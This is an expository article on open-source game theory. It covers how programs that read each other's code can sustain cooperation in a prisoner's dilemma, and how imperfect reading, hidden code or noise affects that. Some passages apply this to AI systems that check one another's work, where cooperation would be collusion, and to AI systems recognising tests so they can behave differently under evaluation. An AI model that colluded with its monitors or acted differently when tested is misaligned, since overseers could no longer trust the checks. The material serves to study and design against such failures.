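# Cooperation between programs that cannot read each other perfectly

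## The open-source prisoner's dilemma

Open-source game theory studies games in which computer programs choose the moves and can read each other's source code before they choose. Its best-known result concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by refusing to help the other, but both end up worse off if both refuse than if both help. Standard game theory predicts that two strangers who play once won't help each other, but mutual help can be stable between two programs that can read each other. This result assumes perfect reading, and in practice a program may get an outdated or incomplete copy of the other's code, or have too little time to work out what it does. Whether cooperation survives such defects depends on how large they are and on what the program does with the code it reads.

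### The game

Each player either cooperates, which lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, or defects, which changes neither payoff. The table lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 earns 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting earns player 1 1 more in both cases, because it saves the cost of cooperating and doesn't change what player 2 hands over, so defection *dominates* cooperation. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. Both players earn 0 at this equilibrium, but each would earn 2 if both cooperated.

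Howard (1988) points out in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that when the game is repeated a fixed number of times, both players defect in every round in every equilibrium. Cooperation can be an equilibrium if the number of rounds is uncertain, but this does not apply to a single encounter.

### Submitting programs instead of moves

In a *program game*, each player submits a program that receives the text of the other player's program as input and then chooses an action. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gave the idea its name and standard form, starting from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can open and compare. Its example is two programmers who must each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use.

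Cooperation depends on the programs being able to read each other. If they could not, submitting a program, however elaborate, would amount to choosing an action, and defection would dominate as it does in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

Write p₁(p₂) for the action that program p₁ chooses when it reads p₂, and u₁ for player 1's payoff in the table. Player 1 then earns

U₁(p₁, p₂) = u₁(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)).

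The pair (p₁, p₂) is a *program equilibrium* if U₁(p₁, p₂) ≥ U₁(q, p₂) for every program q that player 1 could have submitted, and the same holds for player 2. This is a Nash equilibrium with programs in place of actions. Unlike an action in the ordinary game, player 1's program affects U₁ in two ways. It picks player 1's action, and player 2's program reads it and responds.

Letting programs read each other's code makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one too. DefectBot is a program that defects whatever code it reads. Two DefectBots form a program equilibrium, since nothing earns more than 0 against an opponent that always defects. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that every Nash equilibrium in which the players do not randomise carries over to the program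 game, with each player submitting a program that always plays that player's equilibrium action.

### Why two CliqueBots are in equilibrium

In the simplest cooperative equilibrium, both players submit a program now known as CliqueBot. It compares the opponent's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise.

Suppose both players submit CliqueBot. Each copy finds a match and cooperates, so each player earns 2. If player 1 switches to a program with different text, player 2's CliqueBot finds no match and defects. Player 1 then earns 0 by defecting or −1 by cooperating, a loss of at least 2 points. The same is true for player 2, so neither has a reason to switch.

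A CliqueBot that has found that its opponent's program matches its own would still earn 3 rather than 2 by defecting. But a program written to defect after a match has different text from CliqueBot, so player 2's CliqueBot would defect against it. The equilibrium needs a *committed program*, one that applies its fixed rule even where its designer would now prefer another action. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a podcast interview of February 2026, Filan remarks that these programs do not compute expected payoffs at all, because their designers have hard-coded the rule.

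A program can check that its opponent's text is identical to its own without containing a full copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on. Howard's program consists of a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions check that the first part of the opponent's text matches the quoted passage, and that the rest is that passage again in quotation marks. Together these checks cover the opponent's whole text. Howard printed a working version in 37 lines of BASIC.

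Howard also imagined a tournament with five CliqueBots and five DefectBots, in which every player meets every other player once. If cooperating takes 1 point from a player and gives 3 to its opponent, each DefectBot finishes with 0 points and each CliqueBot with 8, earning 2 from each of its four meetings with other CliqueBots.

Several people arrived at the idea separately. Howard credits K. G. Binmore with suggesting the study of players who wear an encoding of their own program on their foreheads. In a note added just before printing, Howard acknowledges that R. P. McAfee had already established the result in an unpublished 1984 article. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it further. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) also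 lists Ariel Rubinstein's 1998 treatment among the sources.

### Which payoffs program equilibria can reach

Tennenholtz's main theorem goes well beyond the prisoner's dilemma. It covers any game with finitely many players and actions, and it needs two definitions. A set of payoffs is *feasible* if some choice of strategies yields it, where a strategy may be a random choice among actions. A player's *minimax payoff* is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player when the player responds as well as possible. For player 1 in a two-player game it is

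v₁ = min over s₂ of [ max over a₁ of u₁(a₁, s₂) ],

where s₂ ranges over player 2's strategies and a₁ over player 1's actions. In the prisoner's dilemma the harshest thing player 2 can do is defect, player 1's best reply is to defect as well, and so v₁ = 0. The same goes for v₂.

The theorem is that a pair of payoffs (w₁, w₂) comes from some program equilibrium if and only if w₁ ≥ v₁, w₂ ≥ v₂, and there are strategies s₁ and s₂ with w₁ = u₁(s₁, s₂) and w₂ = u₂(s₁, s₂). In words, programs can reach in equilibrium every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least the minimax payoff, and no others. Game theorists call this a *folk theorem*, after similar results for repeated games, where the threat of punishment in later rounds deters players from deviating.

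The proof generalizes CliqueBot. Each player submits a program that plays an agreed strategy if the programs' texts match, and otherwise plays a strategy that holds the opponent to the minimax payoff. A player who submits a different program gets at most the minimax payoff, which is no better than the agreed one. Conversely, no equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma can give a player less than 0, because that player could get at least 0 by submitting DefectBot.

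If player 1 cooperates with probability x and player 2 independently cooperates with probability y, their average payoffs are 3y − x and 3x − y. The theorem allows every combination in which neither payoff is negative, which is a wide range. For example, player 1 can always cooperate while player 2 cooperates a third of the time, so that player 1 earns 0 on average and player 2 earns 8/3. Programs that read each other can sustain a lopsided bargain as firmly as a fair one, so the players still have to agree on which one to program.

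### Rewritten copies and endless simulations

The players also have to agree on the program's exact text. Howard noticed that adding a few spaces to one line, and changing the quoted part to match, produces a second program that recognises only itself. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on many of the alternatives, gave Filan a similar example. One player writes a program that cooperates if the two texts are equal and otherwise defects. The other writes one that defects if the texts differ and otherwise cooperates. The two programs follow the same plan, but because their texts differ, both defect and the players earn 0 each instead of 2.

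That outcome is a coordination failure and not an equilibrium, since either player would gain 2 by adopting the other's wording. Players who write their programs independently have no obvious way to avoid it. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, calls the exact-copy equilibrium "fragile and unlikely to be realized in practice".

Filan observes that the two versions behave differently, since each cooperates with copies of itself and defects against the other. They are equivalent only in design. A rule that a program should treat alike any two opponents that behave alike would therefore have to specify which differences in behaviour to ignore.

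The other obvious repair is to run the opponent instead of examining its text. A program could run its opponent, giving it the program's own text as input, and copy the action it returns. This works immediately against CooperateBot, which cooperates whatever it reads. Against a copy of itself, the program never finishes, because each copy must run the other before it can act, and each simulated copy must do the same. A cleverer way of solving for the actions would not determine the outcome either, because "each copies the other" is true whether both cooperate or both defect.

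Howard described this regress and concluded that the rules would have to require an answer within a set time or number of steps. Tennenholtz avoided it by allowing only programs without loops, which always halt. Duclaux and colleagues likewise restrict the players to a set of programs that all halt against one another.

Later work has developed three ways for a program to use its view of the opponent. The first is to compare the opponent's code with a pattern, as CliqueBot does. The second is to prove something about the opponent. The proof-based FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with it. The third is to simulate the opponent. The ε-grounded FairBot does this and copies the opponent's action, except that with a small probability ε it cooperates without simulating, so that a chain of simulations eventually ends.

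### What the standard result assumes

All of this assumes that each program receives the complete, exact code that will choose its opponent's action, with nothing hidden that could change the outcome, and has enough time for the comparison, proof search or simulation its rule requires. It also assumes that both players know this when they write their programs. Duclaux and colleagues call full transparency "a strong descriptive assumption" and point to AI models that outsiders can query but not inspect, and to agents that know little about each other except that they come from the same company.

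The CliqueBot equilibrium depends on these assumptions. If player 2's program reads an outdated file, player 1 can leave CliqueBot in the file, run DefectBot, and earn 3. A hidden instruction to defect would have the same effect. If time runs out during the comparison, the program needs a default action, which the equilibrium argument does not specify. If player 1 does not know that player 2's program reads code, the threat of defection does not deter player 1, who would expect to gain 1 by switching to DefectBot.

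Small failures of these assumptions can do very different amounts of damage. Let δ measure the imperfection, and let L(δ) be the amount by which a player's payoff falls short of the 2 points that perfect reading secures. A guarantee *degrades gracefully* if L(δ) approaches 0 as δ does. A loss of 5δ would qualify, and an imperfection of one per cent would then reduce the payoff by 0.05 points. A guarantee *collapses* if it fails at every positive δ, however small. CliqueBot's guarantee collapses under rewriting, because a single extra space, about the smallest difference two texts can have, makes each player lose the full 2 points. The incentive to keep the program needs the same test as the payoff, because two programs might go on cooperating almost every time even though one of their designers could now gain by switching to a different program.

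Oesterheld told Filan that "robust" is still an intuitive notion in this field, with no formal definition as a solution concept, despite the title of the 2018 paper. A game theorist who came to a poster on the later work with Cooper and Conitzer found that strange. Part of the difficulty is deciding which departures are harmless. Oesterheld's example is an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time instead of always. If cooperating takes 1 from a player and gives the other player 3, that opponent saves 0.05 on average and deprives the other player of 0.15. Oesterheld leaves open how severely a program should punish this. Ignoring every such shortfall gives opponents a reason to take a little more, while responding with permanent defection turns a loss of 0.15 into a loss of 2.

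## Specify what each program can see of the other

The damage from an imperfect view depends on what the view hides. A program that reads all of its opponent's code with occasional mistakes is better placed than one that reads only half of it perfectly, if the unread half can change the opponent's action.

### Kinds of imperfect view

A program may receive its opponent's complete code but sometimes misread it, perhaps because the file is corrupted. Block and Levine (2015), in *Codes of Conduct, Private Information and Repeated Games*, model this as a noisy signal. Each player commits to a code of conduct, which sets out how everyone should play, and then receives a signal of whether the opponent has chosen the same one. Block and Levine (2016), in *A folk theorem with codes of conduct and communication*, treat Tennenholtz's program equilibrium as a special case in which the signal is always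 right. They also consider larger groups in which some players cannot observe others. Public messages can give those players the missing information if at least two others observe each player. With only one observer, a player who deviates could accuse the observer, and the rest would not know whom to punish.

A program may instead see only one fixed part of the other program's code. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) gives the example of a guard who stands at a visible post or at one of two hidden ones. Someone who watches for long enough learns how often the guard takes the visible post, but never how the guard divides the remaining time between the hidden posts.

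A program that cannot see any of its opponent's code may see the opponent's answers to a finite set of test inputs, or a single number measuring how similar the two programs are, as in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022).

A program can also simulate its opponent. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of an opaque program such as a large neural network, but simulating it only requires running it. A simulation may produce the wrong action by accident, which has much the same effect as misreading. If the opponent acts at random and the simulation cannot reproduce the random draw, the program can learn how likely its opponent is to cooperate, but not what it is about to do.

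In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) give an example in which cooperation depends on whether a simulation reveals a program's action or only the probability of that action. Bob's robot asks Alice to lend $100,000. If she agrees, the robot either shares the profit, so that Alice and Bob gain $20,000 each, or steals the whole loan for Bob. Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot first. If the simulation reveals the robot's action, there is an equilibrium in which both do better than if Alice refuses. If it reveals only the probability that the robot will share, Bob can replace a robot that always shares with one that shares 99% of the time, because lending is still worthwhile for Alice. Bob can keep lowering the probability for the same reason until it reaches about 83%, where Alice's expected gain from lending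 is zero. She then can't recover the cost of the simulation, so she doesn't simulate, and the only remaining equilibrium is one in which she refuses to lend.

Alice is a *belief-driven agent*, meaning that when she plays, she takes whatever action is best for her given what she believes about the robot. A committed program can get more. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma player 2's program learns that player 1's program cooperates with probability c, and then cooperates with the same probability. Player 1 earns 3c − c = 2c on average, which is highest when c = 1. If simulation doesn't reduce player 2's payoff, player 2's program does just as well without seeing the random draw.

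### Transparency maps

Duclaux and colleagues represent what a program sees of its opponent as a belief, which the program receives instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns each program on a finite list a probability of being the one the opponent submitted. Both players know the list, which contains every program that either may submit. It includes CooperateBot, DefectBot and, in other games, a program for every other fixed action.

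A *transparency map* determines this belief. τ₁(p₂) is the belief that player 1's program receives when player 2 submits p₂, and τ₂(p₁) is the belief that player 2's program receives when player 1 submits p₁. For example, if player 1's program can find out only which company wrote its opponent, τ₁ gives the same belief for every program from that company. The belief can also be wrong, as when an outdated file leads τ₂ to assign probability 1 to CliqueBot although player 1 is running DefectBot.

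The maps turn the original game into a new one, in which player 1 earns

U₁(p₁, p₂) = u₁(p₁(τ₁(p₂)), p₂(τ₂(p₁))).

This is the payoff of the ordinary program game, except that each program acts on a belief instead of the opponent's code. Equilibrium is defined as before.

At one extreme, τ₁(p₂) assigns probability 1 to p₂ for every p₂, and likewise for τ₂. Each program then sees the other perfectly, and the game is Tennenholtz's program game. At the other extreme, both maps are constant, so every opponent looks the same and the game reduces to the original one. Two DefectBots are in equilibrium under every map.

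Duclaux and colleagues take the position of a designer who controls the maps. They are concerned with AI systems that are supposed to check one another's work. Mutual cooperation between such systems would be collusion, which the designer would want to prevent.

The maps are fixed, so they always assign the same belief to the same program and cannot represent random misreading. Suppose a program always believes there is a 95% probability that its opponent is CliqueBot. If its rule is to cooperate at 90% or above, it cooperates every time. A program that misreads its opponent 5% of the time, however, sometimes acts on a wrong report. To represent this, the map would have to produce a random belief, much as codes of conduct produce a random signal in Block and Levine's model.

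### Undetectable deviations

An *undetectable deviation* is a change in what a program does that leaves what the opponent sees of it unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues define when a player can always make one. Player 1 *has undetectable deviations* if, for every program p₁ that player 1 might submit, every belief μ that the program might receive and every action x, the list contains a program r such that

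τ₂(r) = τ₂(p₁) and r(μ) = x.

In words, r looks the same as p₁ to player 2's program and plays x when it receives μ. The definition for player 2 is the same with the roles swapped.

The theorem is that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of the pure equilibria of the new game are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. "Pure" means that neither player randomises over programs or actions.

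To prove it, take any pure equilibrium (p₁, p₂) of the new game, and let a₁ and a₂ be the actions that the two programs play. Let μ = τ₁(p₂) be the belief that p₁ receives, and let x be player 1's best reply to a₂. By the definition, there is a program r that looks the same as p₁ and plays x on μ. If player 1 submits r, player 2's program receives the same belief as before and still plays a₂, so player 1 earns u₁(x, a₂). Since (p₁, p₂) is an equilibrium, this cannot be more than player 1 already earns:

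u₁(a₁, a₂) ≥ u₁(x, a₂).

Because x is a best reply to a₂, a₁ must be one too. The same argument for player 2 shows that a₂ is a best reply to a₁, so (a₁, a₂) is a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

Conversely, every pure Nash equilibrium of the original game is also an equilibrium outcome here, as it is in the ordinary program game. If each player submits a program that always plays their equilibrium action, a player who switches programs can change only their own action, and the definition of Nash equilibrium rules out any gain from that.

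The first half of the proof treats the players separately, so it still applies to player 1 if player 2 has no undetectable deviations. In the prisoner's dilemma, player 1 must then play a best reply, which is to defect. Player 2 would earn −1 by cooperating with a defector and can get at least 0 by submitting DefectBot, so player 2 defects too. One player's ability to hide a defection is therefore enough to prevent cooperation, so that player has a reason to give up the ability.

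### Half the code hidden

Suppose that every program has two halves of equal length, and that each program reads the visible half of the other without error. The visible half contains one of two instructions:

- cooperate if the opponent's visible half is identical to this one, and otherwise defect;
- defect.

The hidden half contains one of three:

- do what the visible half prescribes;
- cooperate regardless;
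- defect regardless.

This makes six programs. A program that sees its opponent's visible half assigns probability 1/3 to each of the three possible hidden halves.

If both players submit the matching rule with a hidden half that follows it, each program finds a match and cooperates, so each player earns 2. Player 1 can then earn 3 by changing only the hidden half to "defect regardless", because player 2's program sees no difference and still cooperates. Player 2 can gain in the same way, but if both players do this, each earns 0.

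Choosing differently among the six programs does not avoid this. Either visible half can be paired with a hidden half that always cooperates or one that always defects, so both players have undetectable deviations and mutual defection is the only pure outcome. Randomising over programs does not help here either, because "defect regardless" defects on every belief and so earns more than any program with the same visible half that sometimes cooperates. Randomising might help in other games, because the definition guarantees a suitable replacement only for one belief at a time.

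A hidden part that can override the rest of the program does the same harm whether it is one line in a thousand or half the code. Each player loses the full 2 points, so the guarantee fails. A hidden part that cannot affect the action, such as a programmer's comments, does no harm. A designer should therefore identify the instructions that determine the program's action, make sure the other program can see all of them, and make sure nothing else can override the result.

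### All of the code misread now and then

Now suppose both players submit CliqueBot with all of their code visible, but each reading has a 5% chance of mistaking a match for a mismatch or the reverse. Each CliqueBot cooperates 95% of the time, so each player earns 0.95 × 3 − 0.95 × 1 = 1.90 on average. A player who switches to DefectBot earns something only when the other program misreads it, which averages 0.05 × 3 = 0.15.

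If the reading error is η, each player earns 2 − 2η by keeping CliqueBot and 3η by switching to DefectBot, so keeping CliqueBot is at least as good up to η = 40%. The loss from misreading is 2η, so the guarantee weakens gradually as the error grows. At small error rates, either player would earn much less by switching.

Block and Levine allow the two mistakes to have different probabilities. Let f be the chance of a false alarm between matching programs, and d the chance of detecting a program that differs. CliqueBot is an equilibrium when 2(1 − f) ≥ 3(1 − d), or

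d ≥ 1/3 + 2f/3.

If there are no false alarms, detecting a deviation a third of the time is enough to sustain cooperation. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) derives the same threshold without programs. In its example, two firms decide whether to sue each other, and each believes that its decision to sue may leak and provoke the other to sue. Cooperation is rational if the probability of a leak times the loss from being sued exceeds the gain from suing. Here a player gains 1 by defecting and loses 3 if the other defects, so the probability of a leak must exceed 1/3, but a change to the hidden half of a program has no chance of leaking.

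The calculation assumes that every program that differs from CliqueBot is equally easy to detect. Suppose instead that a reader is always right about 95% of the programs on the list and always wrong about the other 5%. Its average error rate is the same as before, but a player can earn 3 by choosing a program that defects and that the reader always mistakes for CliqueBot. A low average error rate therefore doesn't prevent exploitation unless the rate is also low for the program that is hardest to detect.

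### Testing a program from outside

In black-box testing, player 2 sees only how player 1's program behaves on a set of test inputs, so player 1 can change the program's behaviour on every other input without being detected. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that tests deter defection only if the program cannot tell test inputs from those of the real encounter. They relate this to evaluation awareness, the ability of some AI systems to recognise when they are being tested.

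Two programs from their experiments show how a test can fail. TitForTatBot's only test is to run its opponent against CooperateBot and copy the result. Two TitForTatBots cooperate with each other and earn 2 each. OBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. It passes TitForTatBot's test because CooperateBot cooperates with everyone. But TitForTatBot defects against DefectBot, so when the two meet, OBot defects and TitForTatBot cooperates. OBot's player earns 3 instead of 2, so the pair of TitForTatBots is not an equilibrium. OBot does this without any code for spotting tests, because its rule treats the test program and the real opponent differently.

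More tests help only if the program sometimes mistakes a test for the real encounter. Suppose it defects in the real encounter, cooperates whenever it recognises a test, and independently fails to recognise each test 5% of the time. If one observed defection makes the other program defect, the deviating player earns 3 × 0.95ⁿ on average after n tests, which falls below 2 at the eighth test. A program that recognises every test can safely defect in the real encounter however many tests there are. One remedy is to test the opponent on the tester's own code, which makes the test identical to the real encounter. Simulating programs do this, but it brings back the problem of simulations that never end.

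### Whether more sight is always better

Counting programs can show that a player has no undetectable deviations. The theorem's definition requires each group of programs that look alike to the opponent to include a program for every action. So if a player has undetectable deviations, with N programs on the list, V different beliefs that they can produce in the opponent, and A actions, then V × A cannot exceed N. In the prisoner's dilemma A = 2, so a player has no undetectable deviations if the opponent's program can receive more than N/2 different beliefs. This is always the case under full sight, where V = N. The six two-part programs produce only two beliefs, and 2 × 2 is less than 6, so the count does not rule out undetectable deviations there.

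Passing this test does not make a particular equilibrium safe. For example, 100 programs might produce 99 different beliefs, and the only two that look alike might be CliqueBot and a copy altered to defect after finding a match. Deviations would generally be detectable, but this undetectable one would be enough to destroy the CliqueBot equilibrium. For a given pair of cooperating programs, a designer needs to check that no program that looks the same as one of them defects against the other.

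Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether greater transparency always sustains at least as much cooperation. Greater transparency lets programs notice more deviations, but it also changes the beliefs they receive, which may change what they do. In the researchers' numerical sweep, some cooperative equilibria disappear as transparency rises.

Full sight can eliminate cooperation even when only four programs are available. Suppose these are CooperateBot, DefectBot, and two programs, F and G, that cooperate only when they receive the belief that the opponent is equally likely to be F or G. If the maps identify CooperateBot and DefectBot but do not distinguish F from G, two copies of F cooperate and earn 2 each, while a player who switches to DefectBot earns 0. Under full sight, F and G never receive that belief, so they always defect and no cooperative equilibrium remains. A player who could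 write a new program could restore cooperation by submitting CliqueBot. Any answer to the open question therefore has to specify which programs are available.

The answer is simpler in Conitzer's setting, where one player commits to a strategy and the other observes what it can and then chooses its best reply. More visibility never hurts the committing player there, because it only adds to the commitments the observer can believe. In one example with four actions, the committing player gets a payoff of 2 if the observer sees nothing, 3.5 if the observer can tell only which of two pairs the action comes from, and 6.5 if the observer can distinguish all four actions. Conitzer also constructs games with payoffs between 0 and 1 in which making just two actions indistinguishable lowers the committing player's payoff from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and others in which the first distinction the observer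 can draw raises it from 0 to nearly 1. In randomly generated games, most of the benefit came from that first distinction.

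## Recognise the opponent by matching or similarity

CliqueBot's choice depends only on whether its opponent is a copy of itself. A noisy reading can establish this only with some probability, and how much noise is compatible with cooperation depends on which other programs CliqueBot might face.

### A match that sometimes fails

CliqueBot can make two mistakes. Let m be the chance that it fails to recognise a copy of itself and defects, and let f be the chance that it accepts an impostor (a program with different code) and cooperates.

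With f now standing for accepted impostors instead of false alarms, Block and Levine's condition for two CliqueBots to be in equilibrium becomes

2(1 − m) ≥ 3f.

The left side is a player's average payoff from keeping CliqueBot, and the right side is the payoff from switching to DefectBot. An impostor that sometimes cooperates does worse than DefectBot, because it gives up more and receives the same. A CliqueBot that fails to recognise one copy in ten can accept 60% of impostors without making it profitable to switch to DefectBot.

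When two CliqueBots play each other, misreading loses each player 2m. The loss does not depend on f because neither player faces an impostor. A designer should therefore reduce m by loosening the comparison, for example by tolerating a few corrupted characters, as long as f stays within the limit.

The player whose program makes the mistake is not the one who pays for it. If player 1's program misses copies with probability m₁ and player 2's with probability m₂, player 1 earns

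3(1 − m₂) − (1 − m₁) = 2 + m₁ − 3m₂.

Player 1 gets a higher payoff when it fails to recognise player 2 and defects, so player 1 would like to read badly and have player 2 read well. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* includes an example in which the player with less information about the other does better for this reason. If the reading routine is part of the code that the programs compare, a player who makes it less accurate no longer has a copy of CliqueBot, and the other program will usually defect. If the noise comes from somewhere else, such as a poor connection, neither player has a reason to reduce it on their own end.

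### Readable dispositions in a mixed population

A program that meets strangers also loses when it accepts one by mistake. The philosopher David Gauthier examined this problem for people in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His "straightforward maximisers" take whatever action benefits them most at the time. His "constrained maximisers" keep to a fair cooperative scheme with people they take to be constrained as well. According to McClennen's *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (2009), Gauthier concludes that having the constrained disposition is rational under certain conditions. One is that people are translucent, which means others can judge their disposition better than by guessing, though not with certainty.

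Suppose a share r of the population is constrained. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for its own kind and gets exploited. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, the average payoffs are

- constrained: 2rp − (1 − r)q;
- straightforward: 3rq.

The constrained disposition does better if 2rp > 3rq + (1 − r)q, which rearranges to

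p/q > 1 + 1/(2r).

If nearly everyone is constrained, mutual recognition has to be 1.5 times as likely as exploitation for constrained maximisers to come out ahead. This is CliqueBot's condition with p = 1 − m and q = f. The required ratio rises to 2 if half the population is constrained, and to 6 if only a tenth is. With a 5% chance of each mistake, p/q is 19, and constrained maximisers come out ahead once they make up about 3% of the population. Below that share, they meet so few of their own kind that their losses from occasional exploitation outweigh their gains from cooperation.

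Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, use another kind of readability to explain why people in experiments often cooperate when defecting would earn them more. As in Halpern and Pass's example, the other player may notice a switch to defection, but here the player is also unsure whether the other would otherwise cooperate. Suppose a player expects the other to cooperate with probability β, and believes that the other would notice a switch with probability α and defect in return. Cooperating is worth 3β − 1 and defecting 3β(1 − α), so cooperating is at least as good if αβ ≥ 1/3. If β is one half, the player must expect the other to notice at least two switches in three. In a population that is half DefectBots, a CliqueBot that never misses a copy needs to catch only half of the DefectBots. It needs a lower detection rate because it doesn't cooperate with the DefectBots it catches,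 whereas the translucent player cooperates with everyone.

### Which strategies survive imitation

The calculation with Gauthier's agents holds the population shares fixed. Levine and Pesendorfer (1999), in *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation*, let the shares change as players reconsider their strategies one at a time. A player usually adopts whichever strategy now in use earns the most, occasionally copies someone at random, and very rarely tries a strategy that nobody is using. In the limit where random copying becomes rare and trying an unused strategy becomes far rarer, everyone uses the same strategy nearly all the time. A strategy prevails in the long run if it earns more than each rival in every two-way mix where it has at least half the population.

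In the noisy version, each player receives a signal about the other before acting. Let P be the chance of a given signal when the other player uses the same strategy, and Q its chance when the other uses a different one. Consider a population split equally between a strategy and one rival. If the strategy cooperates on this signal, its users pay 1 with probability (P + Q)/2. They receive 3 from one another with probability P/2, and the rival's users receive 3 from them with probability Q/2. The strategy's lead over its rival therefore changes by

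3P/2 − 3Q/2 − (P + Q)/2 = P − 2Q.

The strategy that prevails cooperates only on signals for which P > 2Q. For CliqueBot's match signal, P = 1 − m and Q = f, so the condition is 1 − m > 2f. This is stricter than the equilibrium condition, and Gauthier's agents must meet it too when half the population is constrained. If m and f both equal η, CliqueBot is an equilibrium up to η = 40%, but it prevails under imitation only below 33%. Between 33% and 40%, no single player gains by leaving CliqueBot, but a population of imitators ends up defecting.

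A standard test of risk gives the same result. The choice between CliqueBot and DefectBot is a *stag hunt*, a game with two equilibria, one better for both players and the other possibly safer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a rule under which a player who has no idea what the other will do treats both choices as equally likely. CliqueBot then averages [2(1 − m) − f]/2 and DefectBot 3f/2, so CliqueBot is better if 1 − m > 2f.

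Imitation can also favour spite. Suppose the players have a third action, which lowers their own payoff by 1 and the other player's by 3. Using it on a given signal raises a strategy's lead if Q > 2P, so if η is below a third, the surviving strategy attacks whenever it sees a mismatch. Everyone now uses this strategy, so every mismatch is a misreading, but a more forgiving strategy would fall behind. Copies then earn 2 − 6η instead of 2 − 2η, which triples the loss from misreading. In one of Levine and Pesendorfer's cases, players attack on a mismatch and do nothing on a match, which leaves them worse off than if they had all ignored the signals.

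The published version, *The evolution of cooperation through imitation* (2007), concludes that the long-run outcome is efficient under perfect recognition and otherwise improves with the accuracy of the information. This holds when all strategies are equally hard to recognise. When Levine and Pesendorfer add a strategy that nobody can tell apart from their own, P = Q on every signal for that strategy, and cooperation disappears. Their predictions also concern a very long run. For a population to abandon a strategy, someone has to invent a rival, and up to about half of the others may have to copy it by chance before it does better than the old one.

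### Acting on a measured difference

CliqueBot treats a program that differs from it by one character the same as a program that has nothing in common with it. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* studies programs that instead receive a number measuring how different they are from each other. A mediator might supply the number, or the players might know that their programs come from the same code base.

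In the simplest version, each player submits a *threshold policy*, which cooperates if the difference it observes is at most θ and defects otherwise. A policy of this kind is fully described by its threshold, so the difference between two policies is the distance between their thresholds. Player i's policy observes

dᵢ = |θ₁ − θ₂| + Zᵢ,

where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent random errors with the same distribution. The main example has the payoffs used here, apart from an added constant.

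Suppose the errors are uniform between 0 and 1, and the thresholds are 1/2 for player 1 and 3/4 for player 2. Both policies observe 1/4 + Z. Player 1's policy cooperates if Z is at most 1/4, which has probability 1/4, and player 2's policy cooperates if Z is at most 1/2, which has probability 1/2. On average, player 1 earns 3 × 1/2 − 1/4 = 1.25 and player 2 earns 3 × 1/4 − 1/2 = 0.25.

Each player would do better by switching to the other's threshold. If player 2 lowered its threshold to 1/2, both policies would cooperate half the time and player 2 would earn 1. If player 1 raised its threshold to 3/4, both would cooperate three quarters of the time and player 1 would earn 1.50. Going above the other player's threshold never helps, whatever the distribution of the errors. The player's own rate of cooperation stays the same, because the extra tolerance exactly offsets the extra difference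 between the policies, and the other policy can only cooperate less.

If both thresholds are 1, each policy observes only its error, which never exceeds 1, so both always cooperate and each player earns 2. Suppose player 1 lowers the threshold to 1 − x, with x no more than 1/2. Player 2's policy now observes x + Z and cooperates with probability 1 − x. Player 1's policy observes the same difference but also applies a stricter standard, so it cooperates with probability 1 − 2x. Player 1 earns

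3(1 − x) − (1 − 2x) = 2 − x,

which is less than before. At x = 1/2, player 1 never cooperates, and player 2's policy is still fooled half the time. Player 1 then earns 1.50, and lowering the threshold further only makes player 2's policy defect more. Full cooperation is therefore an equilibrium.

Since player 1's cooperation falls twice as fast as player 2's, the argument holds only if the benefit of cooperation is at least twice its cost. With perfect reading, CliqueBot only requires the benefit to exceed the cost.

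There are other equilibria besides full cooperation. With errors uniform between 0 and some maximum ε, any shared threshold θ between 0 and ε is an equilibrium, and the policies cooperate with probability θ/ε. In another equilibrium, both players submit thresholds of 0 or less and defect. The players still have to settle on a threshold, but a near miss lowers their payoffs much less than a stray space lowers those of two CliqueBots. If ε is 1 and one player chooses 0.9 while the other chooses 1, they earn 1.90 and 1.50.

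These results assume that only the threshold affects what a policy does. A hidden instruction to defect would not change the measured difference, so it would go unpunished.

### The shape of the noise

The maximum error ε can be any size, because multiplying the errors and both thresholds by the same number does not change who cooperates. Larger errors only require larger thresholds. This works because thresholds, and so the differences between them, have no upper limit. If the measure of difference had a maximum, large enough errors would hide any difference.

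The shape of the errors does matter. Suppose both thresholds are θ, and player 1 lowers one of them by x. Player 1's cooperation falls by the probability that Z lies between θ − 2x and θ, and player 2's falls by the probability that Z lies between θ − x and θ. If cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 2, the change does not pay as long as

P(θ − 2x < Z < θ − x) ≤ P(θ − x < Z < θ).

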